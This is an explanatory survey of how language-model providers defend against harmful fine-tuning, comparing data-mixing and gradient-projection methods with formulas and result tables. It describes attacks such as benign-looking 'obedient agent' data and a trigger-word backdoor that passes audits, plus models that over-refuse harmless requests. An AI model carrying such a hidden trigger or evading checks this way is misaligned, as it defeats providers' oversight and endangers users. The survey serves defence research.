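# Defences against harmful fine-tuning that select data or project gradient updates, and how they are compared

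## Harmful fine-tuning and what a provider can control

Harmful fine-tuning is training that weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the person who supplied the training data intended it. The problem is most serious for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example conversations, the company trains its own model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet without receiving the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. If the tuned model gives instructions for making weapons, it does so on the company's servers, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Surgery* that the company may be legally liable too.

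### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model gives more probability to the answers in a set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The loss measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts that answer:

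$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training goes the other way. At each step the provider's software draws a batch of $B$ examples, averages their gradients, and moves the weights against the average by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

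$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i)$$

One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many providers and most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension (rank) of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA also keeps the whole change to the model, $BA$, separate, so the provider can inspect or edit it before adding it to the frozen weights, and several defences depend on this.

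A model trained only on web text will comply with almost any request, so developers teach it to refuse some requests before users fine-tune it. They use supervised examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's preferences between its answers. Researchers who design defences usually assume that the provider keeps a "safe set" of harmful requests paired with safe answers. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about making a bomb paired with the reply "Sorry, I cannot help you."

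Refusal depends on the same weights that a customer's examples will change, and the loss above has no term that protects it. A safety-trained model gives a compliant answer to a harmful request a low probability, so an example containing such an answer starts with a high loss and, usually, a large gradient, which goes into the batch average like any other. It is less clear why harmless data also weakens refusals. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposed explanations for this fragility into three groups. The first is catastrophic forgetting, the general tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. The second is that shifts in the weights, or in the model's internal representations of text, act like an adversary's perturbations. The third is that safety depends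 on a few layers or modules, so damage to those has outsized effects. The explanations can all be true at once, but a provider would want to know which dominates, since each suggests protecting something different.

### The early demonstrations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, how little fine-tuning it takes to make a model unsafe. They fine-tuned two models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The percentages below are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. Qi and colleagues counted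 only answers rated 5 as unsafe.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
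| Dolly (general instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, and the researchers used that prompt both before and after training.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices. For Llama-2, the attack took five gradient steps, since all ten examples were in one batch and training ran for five epochs. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. The attack also affected responses to requests well beyond the training examples, none of which were among the 330 test requests.

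The "obedient agent" data is harder to catch by inspecting uploads, because its ten examples contain nothing toxic. They teach the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers to innocuous requests, such as one for something funny about cats, with a promise to comply. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The accompanying system prompt could break the two models' safeguards only after the fine-tuning.

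Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary public instruction datasets, caused smaller but consistent damage. Both models were more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, so some of the harm from benign data comes from settings that a provider can choose. Qi and colleagues also noted that an attacker could search for harmless-looking datasets that do unusual damage.

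These results are about old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and for its fine-tuned versions. But the training procedure is still fundamentally the same, and researchers keep finding the same weakness in newer open models.

### Who controls what, and where a defence can act

In fine-tuning as a service, the customer controls the data and little else. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker can choose all the examples, including how many are harmful, but doesn't know the model's design or weights. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used, the only training setting customers could change was the number of epochs. The provider controls the starting model, the training algorithm, any data it adds, and whether to release the result. None of this applies to a model whose weights are public, because an attacker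 can train it elsewhere without any defence.

A provider can therefore step in at four points. Before a customer fine-tunes the model, the provider can prepare it so that harmful examples have less effect. The provider does this once for all customers, but the protection is then fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not withstand long training or high learning rates.

A provider can act on the data by rejecting, filtering or down-weighting examples. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 plainly harmful answers through three moderation tools available in 2023, which flagged between 17% and 27% of them. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. Better classifiers therefore help, but none that they tried flagged the obedient-agent examples, and a dataset like Alpaca contains little that a classifier would flag.

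During training, the provider can add safe examples or change the updates themselves. Qi and colleagues tried the simplest approach, adding safe examples, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones cut the ASR from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the model's original 1.8%. With Alpaca, 500 safe examples cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and using 1,000 brought no further improvement.

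After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model and refuse to release it, or try to repair it. But testing can miss harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that each ended in three "magic words" and received a harmful answer, and on 100 safe examples without those words. The ASR was 4.2% on ordinary test requests, which an auditor might well pass, but 63.3% when the magic words were added.

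The following sections cover defences that act on the data or during training, as well as methods that project the finished update after training, replacing it with the nearest update that meets some safety condition. Papers often group the data and training methods together as "fine-tuning-stage" defences. Liu and colleagues split that group into methods that keep the model close to its safety-trained starting point and methods that identify harmful examples or tokens and stop the model learning from them.

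### What providers offer and disclose

As of late 2026, OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop existing customers from creating new jobs on January 6, 2027; fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 go offline with their base models on January 14. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. It also screens uploads, and customers in a thread on its forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complain of unexplained rejections for an "unsafe training file". Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own service for tuning OpenAI models in April. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page that covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, the company checks uploads for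 violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, stops the job if it finds too much, and tests the trained model again before deployment. Google Cloud offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models, but its overview of them doesn't mention screening, so it is unclear whether Google does any. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers tune Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama models, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. According to its *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, AWS runs automated tests that can flag a job's materials as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks before and after training, but neither describes changing the training steps themselves, which are the focus of much of the research below.

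### The standard test

Researchers test nearly every defence with some version of the same experiment. They take a safety-trained open model and build a customer dataset of $n$ examples. A share $p$ of these, called the harmful ratio, are harmful, and the rest come from a legitimate task. They train one copy of the model on this dataset with the defence and one without it. The copy without it shows the effect of undefended fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised training on the customer's data. They then give both copies harmful requests that neither has seen, and a judge, usually another model, decides which answers are unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the ASR, which many papers call the harmful score. They also measure task accuracy, the score on held-out questions from the legitimate task.

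Both numbers are necessary because a provider could get an excellent ASR by returning the original model unchanged, and the customer would have paid for fine-tuning without getting any.

A handful of datasets recur:

- BeaverTails is a public collection of questions and answers with human labels for harm. It supplies harmful training examples, test requests and, in some papers, the safe set.
- LAT-Harmful pairs each harmful request with both a refusal and a compliant answer. It comes from work on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to make it more robust.
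- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model must label positive or negative.
- AGNews consists of short news items to sort into four topics.
- GSM8K consists of primary-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.

The first two tasks have one-word answers and GSM8K requires written reasoning, so a defence that interferes with learning may reduce accuracy slightly on SST-2 and much more on GSM8K.

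Liu and colleagues report typical results without a defence. They hold $n$ at 1,000, so harmful examples replace benign ones as the ratio rises, and they use a moderation classifier from the makers of BeaverTails as the judge. The ASR was 15.1% with no harmful examples, 21.0% with 50, 27.6% with 100 and 25.8% with 150. The drop between 100 and 150 gives some idea of the noise in such figures. These rates are far below those of Qi and colleagues, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the models, judges and data mixes differ.

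The strength of an attack depends on the size of the dataset as well as the harmful ratio. Nguyen and colleagues held the ratio at 20% and trained on GSM8K datasets of increasing size. Task accuracy rose with the number of examples, but safety fell, because a larger dataset at the same ratio contains more harmful examples and takes more gradient steps. A provider that caps the size of uploads to protect refusals would therefore give up some of the accuracy that a customer with a lot of benign data could gain.

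## SafeInstr and Lisa: adding safe examples to the training data

A provider can train on its own safe examples alongside the customer's data instead of capping uploads. SafeInstr and Lisa are the two simplest ways to do this. SafeInstr mixes the safe examples in with the customer's, while Lisa alternates between training on the two sets. Researchers compare nearly every later defence with one or both of them. Both methods help when few of the customer's examples are harmful, but they lose much of their effect as the harmful share grows.

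### SafeInstr

SafeInstr began as a response to open models trained to follow instructions without any safety data, not as a defence against attackers. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the questions as instructions and to write safe answers, most of them refusals. They then trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of these safe examples.

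With no safe examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safe examples, less than 5% of the total, made its answers much less harmful and hardly changed its scores on three general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model began to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and did so on more than half of a 50-prompt test. Bianchi and colleagues call this exaggerated safety. Models trained on safe examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

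There was no attacker in these experiments, and the base models had no safety training to lose. Later researchers took over the recipe, which they call SafeInstr, and applied it to safety-trained models and partly harmful uploads. For $n$ customer examples and $m$ safe examples $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$, it minimises the ordinary training loss over the combined set:

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta; \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)\right]$$

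Qi and colleagues used essentially this method when they mixed safe examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful training data.

### Lisa

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, keep the two sets apart. Write $f(\theta)$ for the average loss on the safe set and $h(\theta)$ for the average loss on the customer's data. The aim is to minimise the sum:

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + h(\theta)$$

Their first attempt alternated between $K_1$ steps on safe data and $K_2$ steps on customer data. This worked poorly unless the provider ran many steps on safe data, which takes extra compute on every job. They tested it on Llama-2-7B with SST-2 data, 10% of it harmful, and used the BeaverTails moderation classifier to judge the outputs. The ASR was 51.6% without a defence, 46.0% with 500 safe and 500 customer steps per cycle, and 48.4% with 100 safe and 900 customer steps.

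To find out why, the researchers measured how far the weights moved between one switch and the next. The weights moved least in the run with the most safe steps, 900 for every 100 customer steps, and that run kept the lowest loss on the safe set. The researchers say the probable cause is "excess drift", meaning that during a long customer phase the model moves towards weights that suit only the customer's data, and a short safe phase can't bring it back.

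Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, a penalty on the squared distance from the last switching point. Each cycle has two phases:

1. Starting from $\theta_t$, the weights at the end of the last customer phase, take $K_1$ steps on safe data to reduce $f(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_t\rVert^2$. Call the result $\tilde{\theta}_{t+1}$.
2. Starting from $\tilde{\theta}_{t+1}$, take $K_2$ steps on customer data to reduce $h(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta - \tilde{\theta}_{t+1}\rVert^2$. The result is $\theta_{t+1}$, where the next cycle starts.

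The gradient of the penalty in the second phase is $\rho(\theta - \tilde{\theta}_{t+1})$, so the pull back towards the switching point grows in proportion to the model's distance from it. If the phase runs until this gradient cancels the gradient of the customer's loss, then $\nabla h(\theta) = -\rho(\theta - \tilde{\theta}_{t+1})$, and the model stops at a distance of $\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert / \rho$ from the switching point. More customer steps won't take it any further in that phase. But the penalty's anchor moves at every switch, so the model can still travel a long way over many cycles, which it must do to learn the task. When Huang and colleagues fixed the anchor at the original safety-trained weights, accuracy on SST-2 fell below 50% even with clean data.

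By default they used 10,000 safe examples, 5,000 customer examples, 100 safe steps to 900 customer steps, and $\rho = 1$. As the harmful ratio rose from 5% to 30%, the ASR went from 49.1% to 53.6% without a defence and from 36.6% to 43.6% with Lisa. These figures look bad partly because the model was poor to begin with: its ASR was about 34% before any customer data reached it. Most of the benefit came from the proximal term. Averaged over ratios from 0% to 30%, the results were:

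| Training method | ASR | Task accuracy (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The proximal term alone was the safest option, but the model learned less of the task. The full method recovered accuracy but was somewhat less safe. On GSM8K, the accuracy loss was larger for Llama-2-7B, which fell from 22.1% to 17.9%, though Mistral-7B rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. So $\rho$ needs tuning for each setting. For example, *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) chose 0.1 from among 1, 0.1 and 0.01 when running Lisa as a baseline.

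### Why a fixed weight fails

Both methods can be written, at least approximately, as minimising a weighted sum of two average losses:

$$L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

For SafeInstr, the weight $\lambda$ is $m/n$, so 100 safe examples alongside 1,000 customer examples give a weight of 0.1. Lisa's stated objective has a weight of 1. But with plain gradient descent and short phases, each cycle takes $K_1$ steps on the safe data and $K_2$ on the customer's, so the effective weight is closer to $K_1/K_2$, or 1/9 at the default setting. The proximal term limits the effect of the longer phase's extra steps, which moves the effective weight back towards 1. In both methods, the provider sets the weight before it knows how much of the customer's data is harmful.

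A toy model shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a model treats all harmful requests alike and refuses each with probability $r$. A safe example then adds $-\log r$ to the total loss, a harmful one adds $-\log(1-r)$, and benign examples don't involve $r$ at all. With $m$ safe and $k$ harmful examples, the total is lowest at

$$r = \frac{m}{m+k}$$

With 100 safe examples, the fine-tuned model refuses 67% of harmful requests if the upload contains 50 harmful examples, 50% if it contains 100, and 29% if it contains 250.

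When the model refuses with probability $r$, the $m$ safe examples contribute a total gradient of $m(1-r)$ that raises the log-odds of refusal, and the $k$ harmful examples contribute a gradient of $kr$ that lowers them. If the model still refuses 99% of the time, 100 safe examples contribute 1, while 250 harmful examples contribute 247.5 in the opposite direction. The model already predicts the safe answers well, so they produce almost no gradient until refusal has weakened.

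Keeping $r$ at 95% takes 19 safe examples for every harmful one, so the weight must be 0.95 when 5% of the customer's data is harmful and 4.75 when 25% is. A provider could set the weight for the worst case, but then every honest customer would risk getting the exaggerated safety that Bianchi and colleagues found. The toy percentages aren't predictions, because real models have billions of parameters, distinguish between requests and stop training long before they reach the minimum. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPARD* that a penalty of this kind gives only weak control because it enforces safety indirectly, as one term in the objective.

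Another problem is that $L_{\text{safe}}$ is an average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that a small average can hide a few severe failures. If the loss stays the same on 95 of 100 safe examples and rises by 2 on the other five, the average rises by only 0.1, even though the probability of the safe answer on those five has fallen to about a seventh of its earlier value.

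### From 5% to 25% harmful data

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with SST-2 as the customer's task. Each upload had 1,000 examples, of which 50 to 250 were harmful and the rest benign. Each defence had 100 safe examples. Training lasted ten epochs. The researchers then used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails.

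| ASR at a harmful ratio of | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |

With 5% harmful data, SafeInstr prevented almost all the damage, but with 25% it left the model slightly less safe than undefended training had at 5%. Task accuracy stayed close to 94% throughout, so a provider that checked only accuracy would have missed the damage. The ASR stayed low and stable during training at 5% but kept rising at 25%. This fits the gradual slide in the toy model, and Yi and colleagues attribute the rise to customer and safety gradients that point in opposing directions.

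The ranking of the two methods is less certain than the trend. Huang and colleagues had found the reverse order when they compared Lisa with a version of simple mixing. At a 10% ratio, ASR was 40.2% for Lisa and 43.9% for mixing. But they gave Lisa 10,000 safe examples, a hundred times as many as in the Gemma test. Yi and colleagues don't report the step split or the proximal weight for the Gemma test. The order also changes with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Yi and colleagues measured an average ASR of 21.8% for Lisa and 30.3% for SafeInstr. Other teams' figures for Lisa vary even more. Its ASR is below 2% at every ratio in the main comparison of *SLDR* (2026), but between 26.3% and 45.0% in *Safety Anchor* (2026).

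Papers also disagree about Lisa's computing overhead. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps and found Lisa 8.3% slower than ordinary training. Yi and colleagues multiplied GPU memory by running time and got 18.3 gigabyte-hours for Lisa, compared with 7.3 for undefended training. A provider incurs this overhead for every customer, including those whose data is harmless.

### More safe data, or less harmful data

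If 100 safe examples are too few, the provider can add more, but which examples it adds also matters. According to *DataRx* (2026), raising the share of safe examples from BeaverTails made models less safe when the customer's task was GSM8K, perhaps because some of the examples were noisy or low-quality. A few examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, cut the ASR significantly, but in some cases adding more raised it again. Chen and colleagues criticise methods like SafeInstr and Lisa for usually picking their safe examples at random.

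Generic safe examples may also miss the behaviour that the customer's data changes. In one experiment, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on research-related examples that were appropriate in their own context. The models then misbehaved more often in situations where privacy mattered. Adding safety data didn't reliably prevent this, even when there was four times as much of it as customer data.

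The provider can instead reduce the number of harmful examples before training starts. Huang and colleagues ran uploads through the BeaverTails moderation classifier, which misses about 8% of harmful examples, and trained on what was left. When half of the original upload was harmful, the ASR was 41.3% for Lisa alone, 41.2% for the filter with ordinary training, and 33.7% for the two together, which is close to the model's ASR before fine-tuning. The test favoured the filter, since the harmful examples came from the same collection as the classifier. A filter of this kind would probably leave nearly all of the obedient-agent examples in Lisa's training data, because they contain nothing toxic to detect.

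## Safe LoRA and later methods that keep updates within a fixed subspace

SafeInstr and Lisa let training on the customer's data move the model's weights in any direction and rely on safe examples to move them back. Other defences restrict the directions in which the weights can move. Before seeing any customer data, the provider works out which directions matter for safety. It then projects updates onto the subspace made up of all combinations of those directions. Projection replaces an update with the nearest one in that subspace.

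### Building the projection

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, get these directions from the developer's own safety training. Developers of open models often release both a base model and the aligned model that they made from it by instruction and safety training. For each layer $i$, Safe LoRA subtracts one set of weights from the other to get an "alignment matrix":

$$V_i = W_i^{\text{aligned}} - W_i^{\text{base}}$$

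The standard formula for projecting onto the columns of this matrix is

$$\hat{C}_i = V_i (V_i^\top V_i)^{-1} V_i^\top$$

The provider fine-tunes the aligned model with LoRA as usual, which gives each layer an update $\Delta W_i = B_i A_i$. It then measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection, treating each matrix as one long vector:

$$s_i = \frac{\langle \Delta W_i, \hat{C}_i \Delta W_i \rangle}{\lVert \Delta W_i \rVert \, \lVert \hat{C}_i \Delta W_i \rVert}$$

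If $s_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the provider replaces the update with $\hat{C}_i \Delta W_i$, and otherwise keeps it. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning becomes unsafe when updates deviate from the alignment matrix, so they edit only the layers that deviate most and leave the others unchanged to preserve performance on the customer's task.

Safe LoRA needs no safe set and no extra training, but it does need the weights of both the base and the aligned model. A company that fine-tunes its own models has both. For cases where the base model is unavailable, Hsu and colleagues tested a substitute, which they made by fine-tuning the aligned model on a few harmful examples until it lost its safety training. The results were almost the same as with the real base model.

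A layer with only two weights, written as a column, shows how the method works. Suppose the base weights are (0.4, 0.2) and the aligned weights are (1.0, 1.0). Then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Fine-tuning on a customer's data changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1). The projection of this update is (0.024, 0.032), and the similarity between the two is 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.35, so the provider uses the projected update. The weights end up at (1.024, 1.032) instead of (1.2, 0.9), and the layer loses most of what it learned from the customer. An update of (0.1, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.98, so the provider keeps it unchanged.

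Real layers complicate this. In Llama-2-7B, the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted are square, and if $V$ is square and invertible, the formula for $\hat{C}$ reduces to the identity matrix. Every update would then be its own projection, and the method would change nothing. In the researchers' tests the exact formula did improve safety, so their computed matrix can't have been the identity, perhaps because of rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix. By default they use a faster approximation:

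$$C_i = \frac{V_i V_i^\top}{\lVert V_i \rVert_F}$$

The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V_i$. This version took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact one, and gave slightly safer models. It rescales each direction according to how much the developer's training changed the weights along it, so it isn't strictly a projection. Directions that this training barely changed almost disappear from the update. Doubling $V_i$ also doubles the edited update.

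### Tests of Safe LoRA

In one test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples (9% of the total). They tested the model with Qi and colleagues' harmful requests and five-point GPT-4 rating. They also calculated an attack success rate (ASR), the share of answers that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The task score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

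| Training data and defence | Harmfulness rating | ASR (keywords) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.06 | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Summaries only, undefended | 1.27 | 9.7% | 49.6% |
| With harmful examples, undefended | 2.63 | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| With harmful examples, SafeInstr | 1.32 | 10.3% | 50.2% |
| With harmful examples, Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 8.8% | 49.8% |

By projecting only seven updates, about 11% of the total, Safe LoRA made the model about as safe as one trained on the summaries alone, and the task score fell by less than one point. SafeInstr did almost as well with just ten safe examples. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Alpaca, where the ten safe examples were mixed with 50,000 others. The average rating there was 2.25 without a defence, 2.04 with SafeInstr and 1.09 with Safe LoRA. The undefended Alpaca model's keyword ASR was 87%, which seems high for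 an average rating of 2.25, but many answers probably contained no refusal phrase and still weren't very harmful.

The method's results varied on other models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers had to project about 35% of the updates, and SafeInstr was still slightly safer. On Gemma, Safe LoRA cut the keyword ASR from 93.3% to 32.4%, the lowest of the defences they tried but still far above the original model's 2.1%. The task score fell by 3.5 points.

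A provider also has to decide how many updates to project. When Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share from 10% to 30% and then 50%, Safe LoRA kept the keyword ASR between 8.8% and 12%, while undefended training reached 80.9%. But they projected 7, 18 and 34 updates at the three shares, and a provider wouldn't know the share. Projecting 34 updates for everyone would be safer, but the researchers found that projecting more layers tends to reduce task performance, which would affect honest customers too.

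### Updates that undo the safety training

The similarity test doesn't depend on which way an update points within the subspace. In the two-weight example, an update of (−0.6, −0.8) returns the weights to the base model, which undoes all of the safety training. But the update lies entirely within the subspace, so its similarity is 1 and Safe LoRA keeps it.

This would matter little if harmful fine-tuning mostly pushed weights out of the subspace, as Hsu and colleagues suppose. *LoX* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite, that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the strongest components of the difference between aligned and base weights. Safe LoRA uses the same difference, but *LoX* defines the safety subspace more narrowly, using only those components. If so, at least some of the damage lies inside the subspace that Safe LoRA preserves.

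Safe LoRA may then work largely by shrinking suspicious updates, whatever their direction. This is consistent with one of its best results, in which Hsu and colleagues trained a model on 100 purely harmful examples and projected every update. The model's harmfulness rating fell from 4.66 to 1.055, close to the original model's 1.058. The two models' scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, were 6.34 and 6.31. Discarding the whole update would have given about the same numbers. The dialogue-summary test is better evidence that the method is selective, since the model kept what it had learned about the task.

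A later method, *CSULoRA* (2026), uses the same difference between weights but drops the all-or-nothing replacement. It splits each update into components according to how much they overlap with the subspace, keeps the fully overlapping part unchanged, and shrinks the others to varying degrees. This should preserve more of what the model learned for the customer's task. But an update that exactly reversed the safety training would presumably be kept too.

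### SaLoRA: protecting a layer's outputs

Li, Si and colleagues (*SaLoRA*, 2025) object that Safe LoRA needs the base model and is sensitive to its settings. They instead look for safety directions in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on as it processes text. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise, from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, when the text was a harmful prompt with a safe answer. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the classifiers' accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. They conclude that fine-tuning changes the features that normally trigger a refusal.

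SaLoRA protects these features in three steps:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model, and collect each adapted layer's outputs, $W X_h$, where $X_h$ holds the layer's inputs.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data they account for, to find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs. Put them in the columns of a matrix $U$.
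3. During fine-tuning, pass everything that the LoRA matrices produce through a fixed filter, $I - UU^\top$, which removes any component along those 32 directions.

The provider computes SaLoRA's filter once and never updates it. The filter keeps the part of an update that Safe LoRA would remove. If (0.6, 0.8) were a protected direction, Safe LoRA would reduce (0.2, −0.1) to the part along it, (0.024, 0.032), while SaLoRA would remove that part and keep (0.176, −0.132). SaLoRA would also reduce (−0.6, −0.8), the update that Safe LoRA lets through, to zero.

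The filter makes training harder, so Li and colleagues set the LoRA matrices' starting values using the layer's existing weights and a sample of the customer's data. They adjust the frozen weights to offset these values, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. With this initialisation, SaLoRA at rank 16 answered 62.9% of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 59.2% for ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA was less accurate than ordinary LoRA without it. Preparing the filter and the initialisation took about seven minutes for a training run of about three hours.

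In SaLoRA's main safety test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on the benign Alpaca data, and Llama-Guard-3-8B was the judge. At rank 16, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 23.7% without a defence, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. The test requests and the prompts used to build SaLoRA's filter both came from AdvBench, which probably helped SaLoRA somewhat, although the two sets didn't overlap.

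It is less clear that SaLoRA withstands harmful training data. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce it in a setup with harmful examples. It did worse than every baseline they reported, so they left it out of their comparison. The reproduction may have failed, but SaLoRA's design could also explain the result. The filter protects 32 output directions and leaves thousands of others through which the LoRA matrices can change the response to a harmful prompt. Harmful training examples directly reward such changes, while Alpaca mostly doesn't.

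### GuardSpace and WSR-Tune: using a layer's inputs

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose instead, tries to make the LoRA matrices produce nothing at all on harmful prompts. For each layer, the provider collects the inputs $X$ that harmful prompts produce and computes the matrix $XX^\top$. The eigenvectors of this matrix with an eigenvalue of zero are directions that none of those inputs use. Together they span what is called the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $Q$, the projector is $P = QQ^\top$, and the layer computes

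$$(W' + BAP)\,x$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. For any input $x$ from the sampled harmful prompts, $Px = 0$, so the layer's output stays the same however much $B$ and $A$ change. The projector is fixed before training starts.

The guarantee covers only the sampled prompts. Protection on other prompts depends on how far their activations lie in the blocked directions, and blocking more directions leaves fewer for the customer's task. If a direction counts as free only when the sampled prompts don't use it at all, there may be none left. A layer of Llama-2-7B typically has 4,096 inputs, so the researchers' 520 prompts would block every direction if they supplied 4,096 independent token activations, about eight per prompt. A working version presumably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero.

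GuardSpace also chooses the starting values of $B$ and $A$. It splits the original weights into components ranked by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts, freezes the strongest and trains the 128 weakest. This "safety-sensitive subspace" lowered the ASR much less than the projector did. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K and 10% harmful data, the ASR was 3.6% for the full method, 5.2% without the special starting values and 52.0% without the projector. The ASR was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 prompts, but settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

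The researchers also varied the harmful ratio, replacing benign examples so that the total stayed at 1,000. The judge was the BeaverTails moderation classifier.

| ASR at a harmful ratio of | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
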